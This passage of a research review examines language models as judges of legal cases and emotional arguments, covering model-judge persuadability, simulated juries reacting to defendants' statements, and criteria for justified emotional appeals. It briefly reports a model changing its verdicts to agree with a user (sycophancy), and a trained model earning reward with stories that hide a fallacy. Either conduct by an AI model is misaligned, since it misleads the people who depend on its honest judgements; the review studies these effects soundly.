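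Emotion can therefore be a proper influence on one decision but not on another. A juror who acquits a remorseful defendant out of pity breaks the rule, but a judge may shorten the sentence because of the same remorse. Emotion can also be evidence. Someone who pleads self-defence has to explain why they were afraid, and a juror who acquits because the fear is credible isn't giving in to sympathy.

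### Competing advocates before a model judge

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, first released in April 2026 and later extended, Suttle and Lillis tested how much the quality of the advocates affects a model judge. They argue that a judge should be open to persuasion but shouldn't decide cases by which side has the better advocate.

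They used 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The judges had split on every one, which shows that competent lawyers can disagree about the answer. The American cases came from a collection of 500 built for *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025). In one case from that collection, Colorado stopped releasing the names and addresses of people charged with traffic and alcohol offences to anyone who wanted to advertise to them. Two lawyers and the director of a recovery programme argued that this violated their freedom of speech. They had OpenAI's o1 summarise the cases and change the names, because models had probably seen the originals in training.

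GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, making 1,200 arguments in total. A judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. It had to reason step by step and then name the winner. There were 20 judge set-ups, mostly pairs of the same model, one with more reasoning and one with less. The newest models date from late 2025.

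The advocates were equally likely to argue either side, so a judge that ignored the arguments should let each of them win about half the time. For two advocates A and B, Suttle and Lillis define

persuadability = |wins for A − wins for B| / (2 × number of contests).

The score is 0 if each advocate wins half the contests and 0.5 if one wins them all. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20. These scores are slightly inflated because the formula counts any departure from an even split, including those due to chance. With only about 100 contests per pair, a judge that ignored the arguments would still score about 0.04. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of contests. Among the large judge models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the range was 66% to 79%.

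A judge can get a low score because it holds to its own view of the case or because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score. Suttle and Lillis then had each judge decide without any arguments before showing it only an argument by GPT-5.1 for the side it had ruled against. GPT-5-nano changed its verdict 82% of the time, compared with 7% to 19% for the large models from the three companies, so its low score in the contests is poor evidence that it holds to its own view.

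Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11% of its verdicts in this test. When the prompt also contained its earlier verdict and presented the argument as a user's reply, it changed 55%. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, which matters less when two advocates compete, because the model has no single user to agree with.

### Reversing the parties

Suttle and Lillis randomised the order of the parties in the main experiment. They then repeated the contests between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. No legal rule makes the order relevant, so any verdict that depends on it is an error.

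Reversing the order of the parties changed 11% to 58% of verdicts, as an earlier section reported, but some of those verdicts would have changed anyway. For most judges, the prompts were not repeated in the original order, so the best available comparison is how consistently each judge decided the cases without arguments. At its higher reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual verdict 97% of the time, so two of its verdicts on the same case would differ at most 6% of the time. Reversing the parties changed 18% of its verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had replaced Gemini 3 Pro by then, gave its usual verdict 92% of the time at its higher setting, so two of its verdicts could differ up to 15% of the time. Reversing the parties changed only 11% of Gemini's verdicts, so the order may not have affected it at all.

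The 58% figure came from GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, even though it chose the party shown first in 51% of its verdicts. In most contests it chose the same position both times, but that was sometimes the first position and sometimes the second, so these preferences cancelled out in the total.

### Legal content or rhetorical form

An advocate can win by finding a point that the opponent missed, which gives the judge more to decide on, or by making the same points more convincingly. To see which mattered, Suttle and Lillis had the advocates write half of their arguments after reading a summary of the arguments from the real case. If legal content decides contests, the summary should narrow the gap between weaker and stronger advocates. Persuadability did fall for 14 of the 20 judges, but only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant for any of them.

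Suttle and Lillis also had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself, with only one copy having read the real arguments. The informed copy won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, taking 51% to 68% of contests. Reading the arguments helped GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, more than GPT-5.1. Suttle and Lillis calculate that the informed copy would be very unlikely to win all eight by chance, but the four judges seem to have judged the same contests, so the eight results aren't independent.

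A further test relied on the assumption that models know American law better than Irish law. If judges respond to legal content, the quality of the advocate should matter more where the models know the law better. Persuadability was higher for the American cases than for the Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. But there were only five cases per country, and they differ in more than how well models know the law. With so few cases, chance alone produces a persuadability score of about 0.07, and many of the Irish scores are close to that.

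Content therefore seems to matter somewhat, but the tests can't show how much because none of them kept an argument's content fixed while changing its style, as Chen and Eger tried to do. The study sorted arguments by whether they relied on the text of the law, its purpose, the wider legal system or precedent, and didn't measure emotion. Submissions that relied mainly on the text did better than those that relied mainly on purpose, but Suttle and Lillis warn that advocates may turn to purpose when they have nothing better.

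### How two law graduates ranked the advocates

Suttle and Lillis showed two law graduates pairs of arguments by different advocates for the same side of the same case, and asked which argument was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs (56%), with a kappa of 0.116. The table shows how often each graduate preferred each advocate.

| Advocate | Preferred by one graduate | Preferred by the other |
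|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.7% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.4% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 47.8% |

Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. One ranked Gemini clearly last, and the other saw little difference among the three weaker advocates. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the model judges respond to some features that the graduates didn't consider important.

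That may be right, but the two groups had different tasks. The graduates compared two arguments for the same side and guessed how a judge would react, while the models heard opposing sides and decided the case. Each graduate also saw each advocate in only 90 comparisons, so chance could explain all of the second graduate's preferences. Giving the model judges the same 180 pairs would have been fairer. Practising judges would be better still, and Suttle and Lillis leave that to future research.

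### Defendants who address a simulated jury

Emotion is central to *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, September 2026), which introduces a benchmark called JuryBench. GPT-5.4 wrote its 500 fictional American criminal cases, and a practising lawyer checked them and sent 67 back for rewriting. In one case, a woman killed her partner with a single stab during a fight. Neighbours heard the argument, no camera recorded it, and he had previously sent her threatening messages. In her statement to the jury, she says that she was terrified for her child and herself and that he came at her with a bottle, and she apologises.

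Every case has two versions of the defendant, one who fits a common stereotype and one who contradicts it, with the same facts and evidence. Twenty models, from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.5, each played 12 jurors whose politics ranged from very conservative to very liberal. Each juror decided each case with and without the defendant's statement, which makes

500 cases × 2 defendants × 2 conditions × 12 jurors × 20 models = 480,000 decisions.

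Wu reports a total of 432,000, which would fit 18 models. Each juror wrote a short justification and then chose "not guilty" or one charge from a list. The lawyer had scored the severity of every charge from 0 to 15, so a change from murder to manslaughter counts as a more lenient verdict.

On average, the verdict stayed equally severe in 76% of cases, became softer in 11.7% and harsher in 12.3%. Fourteen of the 20 models gave harsher verdicts more often than softer ones. Wu compares the unchanged verdicts with research suggesting that most jurors make up their minds early in a trial. The comparison doesn't fit well, because models that read the statement weren't shown an earlier verdict of their own, so there was no first impression that could have persisted.

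Adding a statement also changes more than emotion. The woman's mention of the bottle is a claim about what happened, and no juror read a calm statement with the same claims. The prompt told jurors to "especially consider the speech" only when there was a statement. Nobody repeated a prompt unchanged to see how often verdicts change by chance, so, as with Chen and Eger's rates, the gap between the rates of softer and harsher verdicts is more informative than either rate. That gap was 10 percentage points towards leniency for Gemini 3 Flash and 8 towards harshness for Qwen3.

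To measure emotion more directly, the lawyer rated each statement from 1 to 5 for emotional power and for remorse. More emotional statements tended to receive more lenient verdicts in a modest majority of models. Remorse was associated with more lenient verdicts in a sizeable minority of models and made no clear difference in half. In a further analysis, emotion and remorse helped defendants more in combination than separately, but this was statistically significant for only eight models. Wu's analysis also counts each of the 1,000 statements 12 times, once per juror, which makes the effects look more certain than they are.

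Jurors were generally more lenient after a statement by a defendant whose background suited their politics, and this fit had a stronger influence than either rating. The prompt encouraged this by telling jurors that their background "may affect your decision".

### When a statement backfired

In a bribery case, a juror played by Claude Haiku 4.5 acquitted the defendant when he gave no statement but convicted him after reading one, explaining that charismatic speech didn't overcome the financial evidence and "his own admission". Another juror, played by GPT-4o Mini, also moved from acquittal to conviction, acknowledging a defendant's regret but finding his privileged position unsympathetic.

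Wu suggests that emotional statements may backfire because jurors distrust a moving speech as a performance or treat remorse as a confession. Only the distrust is an effect of emotion, since a defendant who admits a fact would give the jury the same evidence in a calm statement. The justifications can't show how common each kind of backfire was, because a model's stated reasons may not be what changed its verdict.

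### Comparing the simulated jurors with people

Most of Wu's comparisons with human jurors rely on earlier research in legal psychology. One source, *The 'emotional defendant effect'* (van Doorn and Kunst, 2025), reviews 32 experiments, 23 of them with university students. Where defendants' emotions affected judgements of guilt, people usually rated unemotional and angry defendants as guiltier. Remorse tended to make guilty verdicts more likely but sentences lighter, although many experiments found no effect. Context also mattered. In one experiment, remorse hurt defendants who gave no explanation and helped those who denied the offence.

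These experiments varied how defendants expressed emotion, whereas Wu added or removed a whole statement. They therefore only loosely support the claim that the models behave like people.

Wu also asked twelve Americans without legal training to choose verdicts in 25 of the cases, then read the defendants' statements and choose again. The table compares these participants with some of the models.

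| Juror | Softer, 25 cases | Harsher, 25 cases | Softer, all 500 cases | Harsher, all 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.3% | 16.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Average of 20 models | 11.4% | 14.6% | 11.7% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.2% | 5.5% | 15.0% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 18.2% | 20.0% | 18.7% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.3% | 15.2% | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.7% | 17.2% | 7.9% | 13.7% |
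| Qwen3 | 11.0% | 21.7% | 11.2% | 18.9% |

On average, the models come close to the people, but individual models differ a good deal. The direction of the human result is also uncertain, because a three-point gap could easily be chance with so few people and cases. The choice of cases matters too, since Grok 4.3 leaned towards harshness on the 25 cases but towards leniency on all 500. Wu doesn't report whether people and models changed their verdicts in the same cases.

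People's verdicts became more lenient after more emotional statements and harsher after more remorseful ones. The participants were too close to the political centre to show whether real jurors split by ideology as the simulated ones did. Neither the people nor the models deliberated as a jury.

### Which changes of verdict are errors

Suppose a juror convicts the woman in the stabbing case of manslaughter without her statement and acquits her after reading it. The change is proper if the bottle and her fear make self-defence credible, but it is an error under the Nevada instructions if the juror acquits because she is a frightened mother. Choosing a lesser charge because she is sorry would also be an error, although remorse might properly reduce her sentence. JuryBench counts all three changes as softer verdicts, so its rates can't be read as error rates.

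The juror prompt doesn't follow the courtroom rule either. It lets remorse in the defendant's speech influence the decision and doesn't warn against sympathy, so a model that chose a lesser charge because of remorse was doing what the prompt permitted. Researchers could add the court's instruction to see whether the effect of emotion shrinks, and ask about sentencing separately.

Comparing a model with people can't settle which effects are errors, because people break these rules too. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas the judges showed the opposite pattern. Students in the same experiment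 as the judges had also followed precedent and not sympathy. Posner and Saran tried prompting GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, but failed. If sympathy should not affect such a ruling, GPT-4o differed from the judges because it followed the law more closely.

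## Which emotions convince, and when an emotional appeal is justified

Chen and Eger's rewriting experiment considered only how emotional a text was. But two equally emotional texts can have opposite effects if one makes readers proud and the other makes them furious. Greschner and Klinger asked annotators what they felt when they read 300 German arguments. Arguments that stirred joy, pride or interest were rated the most convincing and those that stirred anger the least, with arguments that stirred no emotion in between. The evidence for pride is weak because annotators chose that label only four times, and they agreed little about emotions in general.

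### What an argument means to its reader

Some of that disagreement comes from the readers' own circumstances. *Trust Me, I Can Convince You* (Greschner, Weber and Klinger, 2025) gives the example of an argument for banning plastic bottles. A worker in the bottle industry may fear losing their job and so find the argument less convincing, whatever its merits. Someone who clears litter from beaches might feel relief at the same argument.

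Psychologists call such an assessment an appraisal, a person's judgement of what an event, or here an argument, means for them. Appraisal theories explain emotions as the result of these judgements. The bottle worker appraises the argument as unpleasant and its consequences as important and bad, and so feels fear. Greschner, Weber and Klinger listed fifteen appraisals for arguments, including how familiar the argument is, how much effort it takes to process, and whether it clashes with the reader's ideals.

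For the ContArgA collection, people in the UK and Ireland were asked to imagine attending a town-hall meeting. A speaker, introduced only as an old or young man or woman, made a short argument on a topic such as mandatory retirement. Participants then rated eleven emotions, the fifteen appraisals and the argument's convincingness, each from 1 to 5. Five people responded to each of 800 arguments, which gave about 4,000 sets of ratings. The table shows how some of these ratings correlate with convincingness.

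| Emotion felt | Correlation | Appraisal | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.57 | Pleasant | 0.57 |
| Relief | 0.51 | Good consequences for the reader | 0.39 |
| Pride | 0.46 | Familiar | 0.33 |
| Joy | 0.44 | Consequences violate laws or norms | −0.36 |
| Fear | 0.01 (no clear link) | Unpleasant | −0.39 |
| Anger | −0.22 | Statements violate laws or norms | −0.50 |
| Disgust | −0.23 | | |

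These figures don't show that pleasant feelings persuade. Trusting an argument is close to being convinced by it, so their correlation, the highest in the table, may partly come from measuring nearly the same thing twice. A reader who already favours mandatory retirement is likely to find an argument for it pleasant, familiar and convincing. Participants stated their position before they read the argument, but the correlations don't take that position into account. *ARGUS* (2026), which presents a system that writes arguments for a particular audience, warns that annotators easily confuse a persuasive argument with one they already agree with. *Says Who?* (Weber, Greschner and Klinger, 2026) found that convincingness is also correlated with the personality that readers imagine the author to have.

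Readers of the same argument often disagreed about how convincing it was. One argument was that people past a certain age can't compete professionally, so mandatory retirement is needed for fairness. Its five readers mainly felt guilt, disgust, relief, sadness and surprise, and rated it 4, 1, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Across the collection, Krippendorff's alpha for convincingness was only 0.06. Greschner, Weber and Klinger chose divisive topics to bring out such differences. They don't treat the disagreement as a fault in the data, and they argue that researchers should model individual readers instead of looking for one correct label.

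### Telling a model how the reader felt

*Categorical Emotions or Appraisals* (Greschner, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) used ContArgA to test whether a model predicts a reader's rating better when it is given that reader's reaction. The three models, from 2024 and 2025, were Mistral Small (22 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion).

The basic prompt told the model it was an expert annotator and asked how convincing a person would find the argument, from 1 to 5. A second version added the emotion the reader felt most strongly, and a third added the reader's fifteen appraisals. In two further versions, the model had to predict either the emotion or the appraisals itself and give the rating in the same answer. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings, averaged over five runs.

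| What the model had to go on | Mistral Small | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Argument and the reader's emotion | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Argument and the reader's appraisals | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Argument, guessing the emotion | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Argument, guessing the appraisals | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Greschner and colleagues conclude that appraisals help more than emotion labels. Appraisals did help more for two of the three models, but they made Gemma perform worse than it did with the argument alone. The average correlation across the three models was 0.31 with the argument alone, 0.36 with appraisals added, and 0.38 with the emotion label added. The emotion label was the safer addition because it helped every model.

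Either kind of information can help a model distinguish between readers. A model given only the argument about retirement has no basis for predicting different ratings from the five readers, so it can't be right about all of them. If it is also told that one reader felt relief and another disgust, it can at least predict which of them is more likely to have liked the argument.

The scores for the argument alone are surprisingly high given how little the readers agreed. If the alpha of 0.06 is treated as a correlation between two readers, even a perfect prediction of the average reader's rating would correlate with a single reader's rating at only √0.06 ≈ 0.24, by the reasoning used earlier for debate speeches. All three models scored higher. This may be because the alpha treats the ratings as unordered labels, counting 4 and 5 as no closer than 1 and 5. In that case, 0.06 somewhat understates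 how much the readers agreed.

The models also made poor use of the information they were given. In the same data, the reader's pleasantness rating alone correlates with convincingness at 0.57. The best model had that rating, fourteen other appraisals and the argument itself, but reached only 0.42. Using the pleasantness rating as the prediction would probably have beaten all three models.

In practice, a reader's appraisals aren't available until the reader has seen the argument, and the models were bad at guessing them. Their guesses correlated with the real appraisals at about 0.1 on average, though at about 0.3 for pleasantness. For emotions, macro F1 was 0.12 to 0.14, compared with about 0.09 for randomly shuffling the eleven labels. The models guessed fear roughly three to seven times as often as it was the reader's strongest emotion. Greschner and Klinger had already found that small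 models overpredicted anger and fear when reading German arguments.

Newer models may have a different problem, linking emotions to appraisals much more rigidly than people do. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), whose results include models from 2026, appraisals were enough to tell anger from boredom with 69% accuracy in people's answers and 94% to 100% accuracy in those of eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. If so, these models could miss readers with mixed or unusual reactions, like the one who trusted a claim that bottled water causes disease but rated it 1 out of 5.

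### When emotion hides a bad argument

Anger and trust may affect how a reader judges an argument. Emotion may also keep the reader from noticing a flaw. Chen and colleagues tested this with the fallacious arguments described earlier, which became only slightly more convincing when language models added emotion. Each argument contained one of five fallacies: generalising from too few cases, attacking a person instead of their claim, treating popularity as proof, mistaking coincidence for cause, or assuming what is to be proved.

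The models had four ways of adding emotion.

| Technique | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded words | Swaps or adds words with strong connotations | People who "don't like" K-pop are racist becomes people who "hate" K-pop are racist |
| Imagery | Adds a sentence that paints a picture | More people keep ferrets, so they must be wonderful pets; imagine them darting around the room |
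| Storytelling | Adds a personal anecdote | Paranormal activity is real because the writer experienced it, on a thrilling visit to a haunted hotel |
| Vivid language | Uses descriptive, sensory or charged wording | A cover-up becomes "horrific", and a church a "tainted sanctuary" |

Chen and colleagues dropped vivid language after a trial with eight models showed that it often disrupted the original reasoning. In the main experiment, three people rated how convincing each argument was, named its fallacy or answered "none", and chose the emotion they felt most strongly. They had all completed higher education and had identified an average of 3.8 out of 5 fallacies in a practice quiz.

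The majority called about 91% of the originals fallacious but only about 86% of the emotional versions. With only 200 originals, a five-point drop is close to what chance could produce. Macro F1 scores for naming the right fallacy also fell.

| Version | Naming the fallacy (macro F1) | Convincingness (standard deviations from average) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.563 | −0.03 |
| Imagery | 0.505 | 0.01 |
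| Loaded words | 0.473 | −0.07 |
| Storytelling | 0.468 | 0.10 |

F1 drops by about 14% on average. Added length doesn't seem to be the cause, because rewrites that added more words tended to lower F1 less, though that comparison rests on only about eight groups of arguments.

Loaded words made the fallacy harder to name without making the argument more convincing. Readers can apparently sense that something is wrong with an argument even when they can't say what. But when they saw no fallacy at all, they rated the argument 0.9 standard deviations above average, so emotion is a concern mainly when it hides the fallacy completely.

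Emotion may not explain all of the drop. In the trial, the models preserved the original fallacy in 89% of cases. Chen and colleagues chose the models and techniques that preserved it best, but if even a few rewrites in the main experiment changed the reasoning, readers who gave a different answer may have been right. The experiment also included no sound arguments, so a reader who called every argument fallacious would have had a perfect detection rate. We therefore can't tell whether emotion made people less able to recognise fallacies or only less suspicious.

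Readers often felt different emotions from the ones the models had aimed for, and Chen and colleagues analysed the felt emotions separately. (CALM's four tones likewise describe the wording of an answer, not what its readers felt.) Readers who felt fear, sadness or enjoyment rated arguments about 0.3 standard deviations above average, while those who felt anger or disgust gave lower ratings than those who felt no emotion. Readers who felt enjoyment were best at naming fallacies, with an F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.44 for those who felt no emotion, 0.34 for sadness and 0.28 for fear.

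Chen and colleagues suggest that enjoyment may make people more open to a claim without impairing their judgement, whereas fear and sadness may persuade by interfering with careful thought. Being convinced could also cause the emotion. A flawed argument about a health risk, for example, gives people a reason to be frightened only if they miss the flaw.

Fear had no clear link with convincingness in ContArgA, and sadness was associated with slightly lower ratings. The two studies may differ on these emotions because most readers dismissed the fallacious arguments outright, so those who felt afraid or sad were at least taking the arguments seriously. Anger and disgust were associated with lower ratings in both studies, so that result is more dependable.

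### What makes an emotional appeal justified

An appeal to emotion is not always a fallacy. Chen and colleagues point out that a person whose house is burning has good reason to feel fear. Many datasets don't allow for justified appeals. *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of tests of how models handle arguments, includes "appeal to emotion" among its fallacy labels, and its prompt defines a fallacy as a failure of reasoning that makes an argument invalid. A model therefore cannot label an emotional appeal as reasonable.

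In a November 2026 study, Chen and Eger drew on philosophy to set two conditions for a justified emotional appeal: the premises must justify the conclusion, and they must justify the emotion. The study breaks the second condition into three criteria. Human raters received background information, which Chen and Eger call the context, and scored each appeal on the following points.

- **Logical support:** how far the context supports or opposes the argument, from −3 to 3.
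- **Fit:** whether this kind of emotion suits the situation, from 1 to 5. Pity suits a flood, and pride does not.
- **Proportionality:** whether the strength of the appeal matches how serious the situation is on the evidence, from 1 to 5.
- **Acceptability:** whether social and cultural norms allow the appeal, from 1 to 5. Shaming a vulnerable person for circumstances beyond their control would score low.

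Raters finished with an overall score for justification from 1 to 5. Their instructions told them not to consider whether the argument was persuasive.

The guidelines include a simple appeal to fear, "This chemical puts nearby children in danger." The scores for logical support in the table below come from the guidelines, and the other entries follow from the definitions.

| Criterion | Context reports repeated, documented harm to nearby children | Context reports several studies that found no measurable harm |
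|---|---|---|
| Logical support | 3 | −3 |
| Fit | High, because fear suits a real danger | Low, because the evidence shows nothing to fear |
| Proportionality | High, because the wording is mild for such harm | Low, because even mild alarm exceeds the evidence |
| Acceptability | High, because people expect warnings about risks to children | Low, because it alarms parents without cause |

The words are identical in both cases, so no judge can tell from the sentence alone whether the appeal is justified. Missing evidence is also not evidence of safety, so if the studies conflict and logical support is 0, a mild warning might still be proportionate to the unresolved risk to children. An appeal can also evoke an emotion that fits the facts but is out of proportion to them. If the chemical only gives some children a brief rash, concern is the right kind of emotion, but a speech that called the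 chemical a merciless killer would be out of proportion.

### How people rated real appeals

Chen and Eger collected ratings for 1,176 argument-context pairs, on topics from UK parliamentary debates and from a collection of claims and evidence from Wikipedia. Half of the arguments and half of the contexts were original. Language models wrote the rest by adding emotion to neutral arguments or changing one feature of a context, for instance replacing a report from the United Nations with an anonymous tweet. Five people rated each pair, and Chen and Eger kept the ratings of the three who agreed most with the others in their group. They analysed the 1,028 pairs in which raters had found an emotional appeal.

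One argument called for an end to animal research because animals suffer "agonizing pain, suffering and death". Raters gave the emotional appeal the highest possible strength in both printed examples. They rated its justification 5 when the context described tests in which animals take days or weeks to die, but 1 when the context cited a writer who mentions only mild discomfort and a temporary loss of appetite.

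Two appeals to fear about illegal migration had the same context, in which lifeboat crews recalled rescuing children with chemical burns from leaked petrol. An argument for stopping "these dangerous crossings" scored 4. The other argument, which used a question about how long it would be before the security of every town and city was compromised, scored 1 because the context shows danger to the people in the boats but not to towns.

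The first of these arguments was also the more emotional, and across all the data, stronger emotional appeals got slightly higher scores for justification, with a correlation of 0.23. That could be because serious situations call for strong appeals, so Chen and Eger also compared 893 pairs of arguments that shared a context. The stronger appeal got the lower score in only 20.7% of them. The remaining 79.3% includes ties, which are common on a five-point scale, so this doesn't show that stronger appeals usually seemed more justified. The arguments in a pair could also differ in much more than emotional strength, as the two about migration do. Still, the result is a reason for a judge not to mark arguments down simply for being highly emotional.

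The overall score was most closely tied to acceptability and proportionality, and least closely to logical support. Even when the context was neutral or opposed the argument, appeals averaged between 2.4 and 2.7 out of 5. Chen and Eger take this to mean that people consider an appeal partly justified without logical support, which complicates their first condition.

The rating instructions may have produced much of this pattern. They based the overall score on fit, proportionality and acceptability, and did not include logical support. One of their examples was a socially acceptable emotion in a context that strongly contradicts the argument, with a suggested score of "often 2–3". People who followed these instructions would have given roughly the scores that Chen and Eger report, whatever they thought about logic. To learn what people think unprompted, researchers would have to ask for the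 overall score first, without guidance on how to reach it.

Differences between emotions are harder to explain in this way, since the instructions were the same for all of them. Acceptability mattered most for anger and pity. For guilt it made no clear difference, and proportionality mattered most, perhaps because making people feel guilty requires evidence that they are responsible. Raters also gave reasons when they marked an appeal down for proportionality, and scores were lowest when they said the context contradicted the argument or its emotion. Among the five factors Chen and Eger had chosen in advance, such as how severe or how likely the harm is, unreliable information went with the lowest scores.

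### How well models predicted the ratings

Chen and Eger had two models, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, predict the scores. They had each model revise its own prompt based on its errors on 80% of the data, then tested it on the rest. The table shows the rank correlations between the predicted and human scores.

| Criterion | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical support | 0.363 | 0.400 |
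| Fit | 0.351 | 0.336 |
| Proportionality | 0.327 | 0.367 |
| Acceptability | 0.135 | 0.370 |
| Overall justification | 0.312 | 0.350 |

These correlations are weak, but the raters' agreement with each other wasn't much stronger. On overall justification, any two of the three retained raters correlated at 0.39 on average. A fourth rater of the same quality should correlate with the average of those three at about

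0.39 / √((1 + 2 × 0.39) / 3) = 0.51.

That is a better standard for the models than a perfect 1, and both fall well short of it. It is also demanding, because Chen and Eger selected the three raters for their agreement, and a typical rater would probably score lower. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what the best models can do.

### Copying readers or assessing the appeal

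Two judges can reach different verdicts on the same leaflet and both be correct if they have different tasks. Suppose the leaflet contains the sentence about the chemical and gives no evidence, and most parents who read it are alarmed and convinced. A judge meant to predict how readers will react should call the leaflet convincing, while one meant to assess the argument should look for evidence and, if studies have found no harm, conclude that the alarm is unwarranted.

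The best case for a judge that copies readers' reactions rests on defining a convincing argument as one that persuades a given reader. Under that definition, the reader's reaction is the right answer, and a judge that corrects for the reader's mistakes is wrong. Researchers can also check a judge that copies readers against data without first agreeing on when fear or anger is appropriate. A health agency choosing between two warnings needs to know which one people will heed and which will only make them angry. Anyone trying to limit the harm from misleading leaflets needs to know which ones are likely to deceive people, and a judge that marks down every fallacy may predict that poorly.

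Such a judge needs a particular reader to copy, because an average can hide large differences between readers. The five readers of the retirement argument gave scores from 1 to 4, and their average would describe none of them well. The results with emotion labels and appraisals suggest that information about the individual helps, but models can't yet infer it from the argument.

The case for assessment is strongest when a verdict is used for more than describing an audience. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used a judge to reward a model for better moral arguments, they wanted the arguments to improve. A judge that copied readers faithfully would also copy their lapses, and the model could earn rewards with stories that make a fallacy harder to spot. Jurors must decide on the evidence even if sympathy would move most people in their place. Someone who asks a model which of two arguments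 about a vaccine is better probably wants to know which one deserves belief rather than which one would persuade more people.

A judge can take emotion into account when assessing an argument. By Chen and Eger's criteria, it would be equally wrong to score the animal-research argument low in both contexts or high in both. But the criteria leave two problems for anyone building such a judge. Acceptability depends on culture, and all the raters lived in the UK or the US. The raters also took each context as given, so a frightening claim supported by an invented study could score well unless somebody checked the study.

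A model trained on human scores for justification would still be predicting people's reactions. But it would predict what they conclude after comparing an appeal with the evidence, which can differ from how convincing they find the argument on first reading. ContArgA's participants also said whether they felt manipulated by each argument, and their answers had a correlation of only −0.10 with convincingness, which hints that the two judgments may be far apart. However, they weren't asked whether the appeal was justified, and Chen and Eger's raters were told not to consider persuasiveness. Neither dataset can therefore show how often a model trained on justification scores would disagree with one trained on convincingness scores about the same argument.
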